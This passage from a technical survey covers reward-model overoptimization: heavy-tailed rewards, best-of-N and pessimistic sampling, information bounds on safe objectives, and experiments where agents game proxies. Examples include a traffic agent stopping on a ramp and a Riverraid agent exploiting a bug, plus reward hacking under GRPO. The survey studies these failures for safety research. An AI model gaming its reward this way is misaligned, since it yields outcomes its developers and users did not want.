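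### Tails of real reward models

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how heavy-tailed the scores from reward models are. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens and 16,000 shorter sequences that Llama 7B-chat generated.

The Pythia model's rewards for random sequences looked roughly Gaussian, and so did Starling's rewards for Llama's text. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random sequences was ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The result for Llama's text is more relevant because a developer would use a chat model, rather than random tokens, as the base policy.

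Random samples reveal little about extremely rare answers, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high rewards, using an existing method for finding text that bypasses a model's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, about 1.9 above the average, but Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that gave this answer 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. By the formula for best-of-N, the same divergence would be enough to choose the best of 1.7 million answers.

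Kwa and colleagues measured two fairly small models and searched a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so they can't rule out a heavy tail that a better search would find. They also warn that later reward models may have heavier tails, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world.

Their measurements do not explain why G fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of G, the theory would predict no fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depend on G, so the answers with the highest errors also tend to be worse. Another possibility is that the reward models in those experiments had heavier tails than the public ones.

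Later theory has made only partial progress on heavy tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with a KL penalty when the reward model is somewhat wrong, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example with t at a million, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 16.4 nats and the KL divergence is 0.076. The paper proves that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits average M if the reward's tail is sub-Weibull, meaning it falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This includes some heavy tails, but not power laws.

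### Why best-of-N gets worse as N grows

With a modest N, best-of-N can't produce the extreme policies in the KL theorem, because it never makes an answer more than N times as likely as it was under the original model. It can still do harm, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much from two quantities.

- The reward model's error, s, is the root mean square of ξ over the base policy's answers.
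- The coverage coefficient, C, describes how far the base policy is from a better policy that we would like to match. For each answer the better policy gives, take the factor by which it is more likely than under the base policy, and average these factors. If half of the base policy's answers are right and the better policy gives only right answers, in the same proportions, C is 2.

A low C means that the base policy already gives good answers fairly often. Regret is the better policy's average G minus the average G of the answers we choose. When N is large enough for the sample to represent the better policy, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors,

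regret ≤ R · C · ln(R/s) / N + s · √N,

where M and G lie between 0 and R.

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because a larger sample includes more answers that the reward model overrates. The √N comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let w be the factor by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability. The average size of the error among chosen answers equals the base policy's average of w·|ξ|, which is at most s times the square root of the base policy's average of w². The base policy's average of w² equals the average of w among chosen answers, which can't exceed N, so the average size of the error is at most s√N.

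With C = 10, s = 0.01, R = 1 and the constant factors set to 1, the bound is 0.99 for N = 50. It falls to 0.31 for N = 440, then rises to 1 for N = 10,000.

Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, since a rising upper bound doesn't prove that regret rises. For any N above some constant, there are cases with good coverage in which the regret of best-of-N is at least about s·√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Tuning N doesn't remove the problem entirely, because for every N, some case with good coverage has a regret of at least about s^(2/3). No method can guarantee a regret below ¼·s·√C, since M's scores don't show which answers it overrates. But this limit is proportional to s, so for a fixed C it shrinks faster than s^(2/3) as s falls. When s is 0.001, for example, s^(2/3) is ten times as large as s.

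Best-of-N falls short because N has two jobs. It has to be large to find good answers and small to avoid errors.

### A sampler that doesn't decline

Huang and colleagues separate these jobs with a method called inference-time pessimism. It aims for the policy that maximizes average M minus a penalty on chi-squared divergence, the measure that Laidlaw and colleagues used for visit counts. This policy multiplies each answer's base probability by

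max(M − λ, 0) / β,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor rises in a straight line with M, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

The sampler draws N answers to estimate λ. It then goes through another batch one answer at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to the factor above, and returns the first accepted answer. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base policy. More draws bring the result closer to the intended policy without making that policy greedier, so for a fixed β the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. With the right β, regret is at most about s·√C, which matches the best possible rate.

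For example, suppose half of a model's answers are right, with G = M = 0.9, and nearly all the others are wrong, with G = M = 0. One answer in 10,000 is also worthless but has an M of 1. Then s is 0.01 and C is 2. The theory suggests a β of about s/√C, or 0.007. Direct calculation gives

| Method | Share of overrated answers | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| Best of 1,000 | 10% | 0.81 |
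| Best of 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| Best of 100,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |
| Pessimistic sampler, large N | 0.2% | 0.90 |

The pessimistic sampler makes an overrated answer about 16 times as likely as it is under the base policy, no matter how many answers it draws. Best-of-10,000 sampling makes such an answer more than 6,000 times as likely.

Best-of-10 does just as well in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N comes close to the best possible guarantee if N is well chosen and the better policy raises no answer's probability by much more than the average factor, C. This holds when answers are either right or wrong. They expect their method to have a larger advantage when answer quality varies more finely, as with mathematical proofs.

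Their experiments on questions with right and wrong answers showed mixed gains. With Phi-3-Mini as the base policy, the small reward model OASST and 8,192 answers to each GSM8K question, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the base policy. The pessimistic sampler raised it by 0.9 per cent, which is within the margin of error. With a larger reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic sampler by 12.4 per cent. The comparison favoured the pessimistic sampler, because the researchers tuned β but kept N fixed. The best β depends on s and C, which the designer may not know.

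### Penalizing individual answers

Yu and colleagues argue that this sampler is too conservative because it limits every departure from the base policy, even where the reward model is accurate. It therefore avoids some answers that are unusual but better. Their own penalty, which they call caution, instead lowers the scores of individual unusual answers.

The method judges how unusual an answer is by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The worse the network's prediction for a new answer, the larger the penalty. In one case, a long answer with the wrong result had the highest reward of 1,000 answers, but with the penalty it dropped to 996th.

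On harder questions, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The network was trained only on GSM8K, then tested on BIG-Bench Hard, which includes non-mathematical problems. With 512 answers, the reward model alone chose a correct answer 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for the combined score and 22.1 per cent for the penalty alone. So a proxy can be bad enough that choosing the most typical answer works better than using the proxy, even with a penalty.

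Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(ln N), but their proof covers only a linear model with strong assumptions. In practice, caution's success depends on how well the network distinguishes unfamiliar answers from familiar ones. Larger networks predicted the features more accurately but led to worse choices, apparently because their predictions were also accurate for unusual answers.

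### Choosing less sharply

Soft best-of-N also draws N answers, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(M/T). At a temperature T near zero it becomes ordinary best-of-N, and at a very high temperature it returns an ordinary draw from the base policy. Aminian and colleagues prove that, when M lies between 0 and R,

KL ≤ ln( N / (1 + (N−1)·e^(−R/T)) ).

The right-hand side never exceeds R/T, however large N is. With R = 1 and T = 0.5, even a million draws can't move the policy more than 2 nats. As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the optimal policy for a KL penalty with β = T.

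Choosing T is still a problem. In the example with one overrated answer in 10,000, T = 0.1 and a very large N give an average G of 0.90, as good as the pessimistic sampler. Lowering T to 0.01 reduces average G to 0.17, because the overrated answer's advantage of 0.1 in M then multiplies its relative probability by 22,000, compared with only 2.7 at T = 0.1.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret. For ordinary best-of-N, their bound depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer. For soft best-of-N, it depends on an average that gives extra weight to large errors, and this extra weight increases as the temperature T falls. Softening also adds a term proportional to T, because it sometimes passes over the best answer. They give a condition under which the soft version has the smaller bound, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that its regret is smaller.

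In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and another language model judged the replies. With a weak reward model, the performance of best-of-N declined at large N, and softening the selection reduced the decline. If the reward model has no error, their bounds are better for ordinary best-of-N than for the softened version.

### Whether N or KL can measure optimization strength

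Because KL divergence is an average of logarithms, it can stay small even when a few answers become far more likely. In the power-law example, the base policy gives an answer with an error above a million about once in a trillion draws. The new policy makes such answers 3.6 billion times as likely, but still gives them so rarely that the divergence is only 0.076 nats.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, keep more of this information by using a coverage profile. For each N, the profile gives the share of a policy's answers that are at least N times as likely under the policy as under a reference model. They prove that this share is at most KL/ln(N/e), and the power-law example nearly reaches this bound. They use the profile to study whether best-of-N will succeed when the reward is accurate. In a graph-reasoning task, a model's KL divergence from the data kept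 improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success at large N.

A policy's KL divergence can also increase without any optimization, for example when its wording changes in ways that affect neither M nor G. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization. They conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different methods, though it gave consistent trends within each one. So when M has a light tail, KL divergence gives only an upper limit on how much optimization took place, and when M has a heavy tail, it gives no limit.

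Knowing N puts a firmer limit on the worst that sampling can do than knowing the KL divergence does. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the average size of the error among chosen answers is at most N times its average under the base policy, even if the tail is heavy. But N is defined only for optimizers that draw independent answers from a known base policy and pick the best, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no N. The same N can also be harmless with one reward model and ruinous with another, so predicting the effect on G requires knowing how large the reward model's errors are on the answers that optimization makes more likely.

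## How much information a safe objective must contain

A designer can try to write a proxy that stays safe under unlimited optimization, instead of limiting how far the agent optimizes. The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, gives a lower bound on how many bits of information about the true goal such a proxy must contain. The bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard it is to predict which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.

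### Rewards that depend only on outcomes

In the paper's model, an outcome is everything the agent will observe from now on. For a coding agent, this includes users' future requests, the data it reads and the logs from testing and using its code. The true reward G(o) and the proxy reward M(o) depend only on the outcome o, not on the actions that led to it. The paper calls such objectives consequentialist. The designer fixes M before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the exact probability of each outcome under each policy and chooses the policy with the highest average M.

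For example, suppose a coding agent could face any of a million equally likely situations. In each one it can bring about any of 1,000 outcomes, none of which is possible in any other situation. One outcome in a hundred is safe, with G = 1, and the rest are disasters, with G = 0.

Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two kinds of uninformed behaviour. The best uninformed policy is the one we would choose if we knew neither G nor the environment, which in the example might be to do nothing. If people have already arranged the company's affairs so that doing nothing is safe in 90 per cent of circumstances, its average G is 0.9. The paper treats this as today's level of performance.

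An uninformed reward is a proxy M with no information about G, such as a list of random numbers. An agent that maximizes it picks one of the 1,000 available outcomes without regard to G, so its average G is 0.01. Although this agent knows its environment perfectly, it does far worse than an agent that does nothing.

An instruction to do nothing would take hardly any bits, but M can't express it because M ranks outcomes. Doing nothing leads to a different outcome in each set of circumstances, so to make the agent do nothing, the designer would have to give a high M to all of those outcomes.

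### The theorem

The mutual information I(G; M) measures how much M reveals about G. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. For example, if G is equally likely to be any of eight functions and M identifies which one, the mutual information is 3 bits. If M narrows the eight down to two equally likely functions, the mutual information is 2 bits. If the designer sends the agent a message of fixed length, and M depends on G only through that message, the message must have at least I(G; M) bits.

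An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy can produce it, averaged over the possible environments. In the example, every outcome has an attainability of one in a million, because the agent can produce it with certainty in one set of circumstances and not at all in the others.

Let v be the lowest average G that the designer considers safe, and let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Let q be the average G from maximizing an uninformed reward, plus half the standard deviation of that G. The standard deviation is there to allow for negative rewards. We can leave it out if G is never negative, so q is 0.01 in the example. The theorem states that an exact maximizer of M can have an average G of at least v only if

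I(G; M) ≥ D(v‖q) / p,

where D(v‖q) = v · log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

D(v‖q) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability q. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that G is independent of which outcomes the agent can attain.

### Why the bits add up

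The proof is short for cases like the example, where exactly one of 1/p equally likely groups of outcomes is attainable.

1. In each group i, let cᵢ be the outcome with the highest M, and let vᵢ be the probability that cᵢ is safe. M determines every cᵢ, so M carries at least as much information about G as the full list of choices does.
2. If the choice of cᵢ had nothing to do with G, it would be safe with probability q. KL divergence can't increase when we ignore everything except whether the chosen outcome is safe. The choice must therefore carry at least D(vᵢ‖q) bits about the rewards in its group.
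3. The rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group is no help with another. The total is at least the sum of D(vᵢ‖q) over all groups.
4. Each group is equally likely to be the attainable one, so the agent's average G is the average of the vᵢ, which must be at least v. D is a convex function of its first argument, so the sum is smallest when every vᵢ equals v. There are 1/p groups, and the total is therefore at least D(v‖q)/p.

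The designer has to put information about every group into M because M must be ready before anyone knows which group will be attainable. Marklund and colleagues compare M to a contingency plan that lists enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be available. The general proof has no separate groups, but no outcome can receive more than p of the agent's probability on average, so M has to get roughly the top 1/p outcomes in its ranking right.

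### Whether the requirement is prohibitive

Marklund and colleagues argue that no designer could supply this much information. They estimate that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

The formula can give much smaller numbers. The table shows the bound for v = 0.5, calculated directly from the theorem. These figures don't appear in the paper.

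| q | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 291 bytes | 291 kilobytes | 291 megabytes |
| one in a million | 1.1 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 2^(−1000) | 62 kilobytes | 62 megabytes | 62 gigabytes |

With q = 0.01 and p = 10^(−6), the bound is about 2.3 million bits, which is smaller than many photo files. With q = 2^(−1000), it is about 500 million bits. Safe outcomes could be that rare if an agent had to make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and only one sequence of answers was safe.

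The bound grows in proportion to 1/p but only with the logarithm of 1/q. When p is one in a million, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion for the bound to reach a million terabytes. The paper's estimate is so much higher because it is based on the bits needed to write down a particular outcome, while D(v‖q) depends on the bits needed to identify some safe outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, that takes only about 6.6 bits, even if each outcome is terabytes long.

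In the example, a small file would be enough. For half of the million sets of circumstances, the designer finds a safe outcome and records its position among the 1,000 available outcomes, which takes 10 bits each time. M is 1 for the recorded outcomes and 0 for all others. The agent's average G is then 0.505, and the file contains 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. A complete description of G would take about 81 million bits.

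An average of 0.5 is a low standard, because it means a disaster in half of all cases. But raising v to 0.99 only increases the bound to 6.5 million bits.

Producing the file could still take a lot of work, because the designer would have to examine about 100 outcomes in each set of circumstances to find a safe one, or 50 million in total. The theorem doesn't count this work. Developers can get information by asking people to compare two answers, but each comparison supplies at most one bit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison label can be very unpredictable and yet carry almost no information about the reward that people would endorse after deliberation. If labels agree with G only 60 per cent of the time, each one supplies at most 0.029 bits. Collecting 2.3 million bits would then take at least about 80 million comparisons, and 500 million bits would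 take at least about 17 billion. Comparisons aren't the only source, because a reward model built on a language model also contains whatever the language model has learned about human preferences from text. The theorem counts this information too.

### How rare safe outcomes are

The paper assumes that maximizing an uninformed reward yields an average value, q, close to zero. If q is higher, the designer needs less information. With q = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls to about 126,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. If q is at least v, the theorem does not require any information.

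*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a closely related premise, which it calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue their values so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. The paper finds significant obstacles for a representative informal argument and for a leading formal one, which uses a model by Turner and colleagues. The claim could still be true, but these obstacles suggest that a q near zero needs support of its own, which the theorem doesn't provide because it takes q as given. The paper isn't a reply to Marklund and colleagues.

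### What the independence assumptions do

If rewards are independent across outcomes, a designer who learns that one outcome is safe learns nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single character in a log file. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, the rewards of different cells are independent, and the agent knows which outcomes each cell contains. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of a cell, the highest probability with which any policy can produce an outcome in it.

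Marklund and colleagues expect this to make little difference. They consider an environment without randomness in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. The cell is then no more attainable than any one of its outcomes.

The bound depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a cell contains 10,000 outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If the outcomes are always attainable together, p stays at one in a million and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach some outcome in the cell in about 1 per cent of environments, and the bound falls to about 234 bits. A real agent is probably somewhere in between. An agent that can't produce one particular working program can often produce another that its users would like just as much.

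The bound can also only be so large while its assumptions hold, because M can't contain more information about G than G contains. A requirement of a million terabytes therefore presupposes that the designer's preferences contain at least a million terabytes of independent facts. That seems doubtful if people derive their judgements from a much smaller number of general concerns. A designer who could write those concerns down would then need far fewer bits.

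The other independence assumption is that G is independent of the set of attainable outcomes. This can hold even if people have arranged the world so that doing nothing is safe, because that changes which action leads to which outcome, not which outcomes are attainable. But it fails if safe outcomes tend to be easier to bring about than unsafe ones. The proof also assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment beyond what can be learned from G. A designer who could rule out 99 per cent of the circumstances in the example in advance would need only a hundredth as much information.

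Because p describes the most attainable outcome, the bound is very weak if there is even one outcome that the agent can produce almost anywhere. With p close to 1 and q = 0.01, the bound is only 2.3 bits. Switching itself off might be such an outcome, if the agent's observations then stop. A proxy that rewarded only switching off would be easy to write and perhaps safe, but it would make the agent useless.

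### Enough information can still be the wrong information

The theorem gives a necessary condition, so a proxy can contain more than the minimum information and still lead to disaster. In one model from Cross and colleagues, the world has a finite number of states, and G and M both lie between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that M differs from G on at most a share β of the states. If no state has a G of 1, a single wrong value can send an optimizer to the worst state, because M can give that state a 1.

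In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. Letting both trains go straight on has a G of 0.9, diverting only one train has a G of 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which one, and diverting both causes a crash, with a G of 0. A proxy that matches G on the three harmless settings but assigns the crash a value of 1 passes any test that allows one error in four.

If some states are perfect, with a G of 1, a disastrous proxy has to undervalue all of them as well as overvalue a bad one. Cross and colleagues therefore find that designers can tolerate more errors when there are more perfect states. But perfect states help only if the agent can reach them. In the coding example, about 10 million outcomes are safe, but only about ten of them are available in any one set of circumstances, so eleven wrong values out of a billion are enough to cause a disaster in those circumstances.

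These results concern the worst proxy that could pass a test, whereas Marklund and colleagues' bound concerns the average over possible true rewards.

Both papers also assume an agent that gets what it aims for. Marklund and colleagues' agent knows its environment exactly, so only M can cause failure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that even a perfect objective isn't enough if the agent's world model is wrong.

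### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem concerns a weaker optimizer. It starts from P₀, which chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, and it maximizes

λ · (average M) − (KL divergence from P₀).

The parameter λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0, the agent follows P₀. The theorem is that for any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget and some positive λ give a higher average G than the best uninformed policy. It requires only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. This is called Goldilocks' law because the right amount of pressure is neither zero nor unlimited.

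The proof uses the proxy M = ηG + noise, where the noise is independent of G and η is a small positive number. Making η small enough brings I(G; M) below any budget. The optimal agent multiplies each policy's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(λ · average M), which slightly favours policies with a higher G. At λ = 0, average G rises at a rate of η times the average variance of G among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough positive λ must raise average G.

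For example, suppose one policy has a G of 1 and another has a G of 0.8, and as far as anyone knows, each is equally likely to be the better one. The variance of G is then 0.01. With η = 0.1 and standard Gaussian noise on each outcome, M contains only about 0.00014 bits about which policy is better. At λ = 1, average G rises from 0.9 to about 0.9007. So the law guarantees an improvement, but it may be tiny if the proxy is poor.

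The paper illustrates the law with a curve that rises above today's performance as capabilities grow and then falls into catastrophe, but the theorem establishes only the start of the rise. Because the KL divergence must stay finite, this agent uses only the best uninformed policies, whatever λ is. The exact maximizer in the first theorem chooses among all policies, so raising λ doesn't turn this agent into that maximizer. The appendix shows that the same initial rise occurs from any starting distribution, including one that gives every policy some probability. From that kind of distribution, a large λ can lead to the exact maximizer's choice, but the first improvement is then over the starting distribution, not over the best uninformed policy.

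Neither theorem gives the λ at which performance peaks, so choosing it is as hard as choosing a KL budget for a language model.

### Supplying the information later

Limiting an agent's capabilities also limits what it can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating M as the agent works. The agent could get feedback from the designer on its actions, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its environment what the designer wants.

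In the coding example, a designer who has to write M in advance needs millions of bits. Waiting until the circumstances are known could reduce this to 10 bits, enough to give the position of one safe outcome among the 1,000 available. The factor of 1/p disappears because the designer no longer has to plan for circumstances that never arise.

The designer can supply less information only if the agent waits for the answer and the designer can judge the outcomes the agent describes. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when updating averts catastrophe to future work. They also leave open what happens when developers stop training a system early and then deploy it with fixed parameters. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximize any objective once deployed, so the first theorem applies to it only if it behaves as though it did.

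## Experiments that hold the proxy fixed and vary the optimizer

If the learning algorithm doesn't matter, two optimizers that optimize the same proxy M equally hard should have about the same effect on G. Researchers can test this by keeping M fixed, changing the optimizer or its strength, and measuring G separately.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring how G changes under optimization takes a very large number of human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score defined G. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

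With both optimizers, G rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and count G from the base policy's score. The fitted formulas are

- best-of-N: G = d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: G = d · (α − β·ln d)

The values of α and β depend on the optimizer and the proxy. A larger α makes G rise faster, and a larger β makes the gains diminish sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, since optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The second formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

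Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table shows the two shapes for illustrative coefficients, with β = 0.2 for both methods, α = 1 for best-of-N, and α = 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | G, best-of-N | G, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
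| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | −3.6 | 1.48 |

Nobody could check the lower rows for best-of-N, because reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples. But the researchers chose their formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it made accurate predictions up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so G peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size. With α fixed, the peak's position is very sensitive to β because β appears in an exponent. In the example, raising β from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the peak from 55 nats to 16.

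The two optimizers' curves differ when plotted against KL divergence but look much more alike when plotted against M. Even then, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between M and G, and later reaches a higher G than best-of-N.

At a given divergence, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised M but didn't measurably raise G. The penalty had the same effect on G as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

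These experiments used a large reward model as the ground truth, and some of its scores were odd. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge" and best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes as structural vulnerabilities. The large model scored the sponge answer 0.48 and the pothole answer 0.55. The experiments therefore measure how far small reward models depart from the large one, and leave out any further gap between the large model and what people want. All the reward models also shared one architecture, and Gao and colleagues caution that correlations between reward models might keep the results from transferring to human judges.

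### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the capability of agents trained on nine hand-written proxies. Their four environments were the Atari game Riverraid and simulators of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment. They mainly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Each environment used only one learning algorithm, so these experiments test optimization strength, not the choice of algorithm.

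As capability increased, G fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly for four of them. In the traffic simulator, which Laidlaw and colleagues later reused, small networks learned to merge onto the motorway with little disturbance to other cars. Networks above a certain size instead learned to raise the average speed by stopping on the ramp.

Some of the other failures depend on a debatable choice of G. In the epidemic simulator, G included political cost and M didn't. Larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals began to fill, which kept both illness and average restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because early restrictions may be unpopular. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, larger networks did better on both M and G. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane safely parked at the start.

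When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, M stayed roughly constant while G fell. So even M doesn't fully measure how strongly an agent optimizes, since two agents can reach the same M through behavior that affects G differently.

The sudden drops contrast with the smooth curves from the language model experiments, which may be partly because those curves average over many questions. An average can decline smoothly even if the answer to each question changes abruptly. Gao and colleagues note that G follows no clean trend on individual questions, and best-of-N answered the question about holes well at N = 10 and badly at N = 100. A designer who extrapolates the average could then miss a sudden failure on a particular task.

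### Training directly on preferences

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The policy defines an implicit reward, equal to a constant times ln(π/π₀), which is high for answers that training has made more likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarizing Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint, and measured G by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one from the dataset.

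This is a looser test than a frozen reward model, because the preference data stay the same but the implicit reward changes with the policy. All three methods still produced a hump-shaped curve. With loose constraints, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and then fell. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

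Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted them about equally well. The results therefore don't distinguish between the two shapes.

Rafailov and colleagues also explain why the objective may not determine the final policy. Suppose the data contain two contradictory labels, one for A over B and the other for B over A, and the base policy gives answers A and B equal probability. DPO's loss is lowest when the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each of them half the time satisfies this, but so does one that always gives a third answer, C, which nobody judged. These policies have the same loss, so the starting point and the training algorithm determine which one emerges. Theorems about exact maximizers set such ties aside, but here the tied policies include some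 whose answers are of unknown quality.

### A rerun with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues ran the closest recent repetition of the 2022 experiment. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They then compared best-of-N with exponential tilting, which reweights sampled answers to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

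For each proxy, they recorded the highest average G that each optimizer reached. This peak closely followed a + b·√(ln n), where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. With the smallest proxy, the fit explained 99.2 per cent of the variation for best-of-N and 99.1 per cent for tilting. With the largest proxy, it explained 97.2 and 97.0 per cent. The same form still fitted well, though slightly less closely, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

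Rewards were skewed for all four prompts whose reward distributions the researchers examined, so the pattern seems to hold despite some departure from the Gaussian distribution their theory assumes. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because a formula with ln n in place of √(ln n) explained 99.0 per cent for best-of-N with the smallest proxy.

These results suggest that the amount of preference data affects the best achievable G in much the same way for both optimizers. But both chose from the same 8,192 answers per prompt, and neither trained a policy. Reinforcement learning could move a policy towards answers that would hardly ever appear in such a sample, so it may not follow the same pattern.

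### Different training algorithms on the same reward

PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the others', so it doesn't need this network.

Recent comparisons of PPO and GRPO disagree about how much the choice of algorithm matters. *AgentArk* (2026) froze a reward model that scores steps of reasoning, then trained language models against it with each algorithm. In eight comparisons on mathematical and medical questions, the accuracies differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to call software functions for users who speak different languages, with the same reward and training budget for both algorithms. GRPO's function calls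 were correct 66.9 per cent of the time and PPO's 58.4 per cent. That comparison uses each algorithm's best checkpoint, so it would hide any later fall in accuracy. Neither experiment shows how G changed as M rose.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies reward hacking in training where an automatic check decides which answers earn reward. As a parameter of the experiment increased, GRPO went from reducing the share of hacked answers by 0.10 to increasing it by 0.66. Plain stochastic gradient descent showed the same reversal, but at a parameter value of 0.07, compared with 0.27 for GRPO. Between those values, gradient descent increased hacking while GRPO reduced it.

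Sharing a policy across prompts also mattered. Under plain gradient descent, a single policy trained on all prompts went from hacking in 5 per cent of cases to hacking in every case, and its accuracy fell from 93 per cent to zero. When each prompt had its own policy, hacking stayed below the base model's level throughout. This difference is hard to explain from the proxy alone. A learner that shares parameters can carry an exploit from one prompt to another, and theorems that leave out the learner cannot represent this.

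### What a KL penalty changes

In image generation, *GARDO* (2025) reports that GRPO without a KL penalty reached a high M but scored poorly on measures of image quality that were not part of the reward. The images were noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Adding a KL penalty reduced the problem but left M more than 10 points lower after the same amount of computation.

This result and Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty doesn't improve G could both hold, because Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas the image study compared them after equal computation. A penalty that only slowed the optimizer would give lower M and better images after the same number of steps.

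Other results in the image study are harder to attribute to slower optimization. GRPO normally divides its reward comparisons by their standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. Removing this step improved the outside measures while largely preserving M and the speed of learning. The paper's method, which applies the penalty selectively and adapts it during training, learned as fast as training without a penalty and scored better on the outside measures. These changes affected how well M tracked other signs of quality, although the outside measures are also only proxies for what people want.

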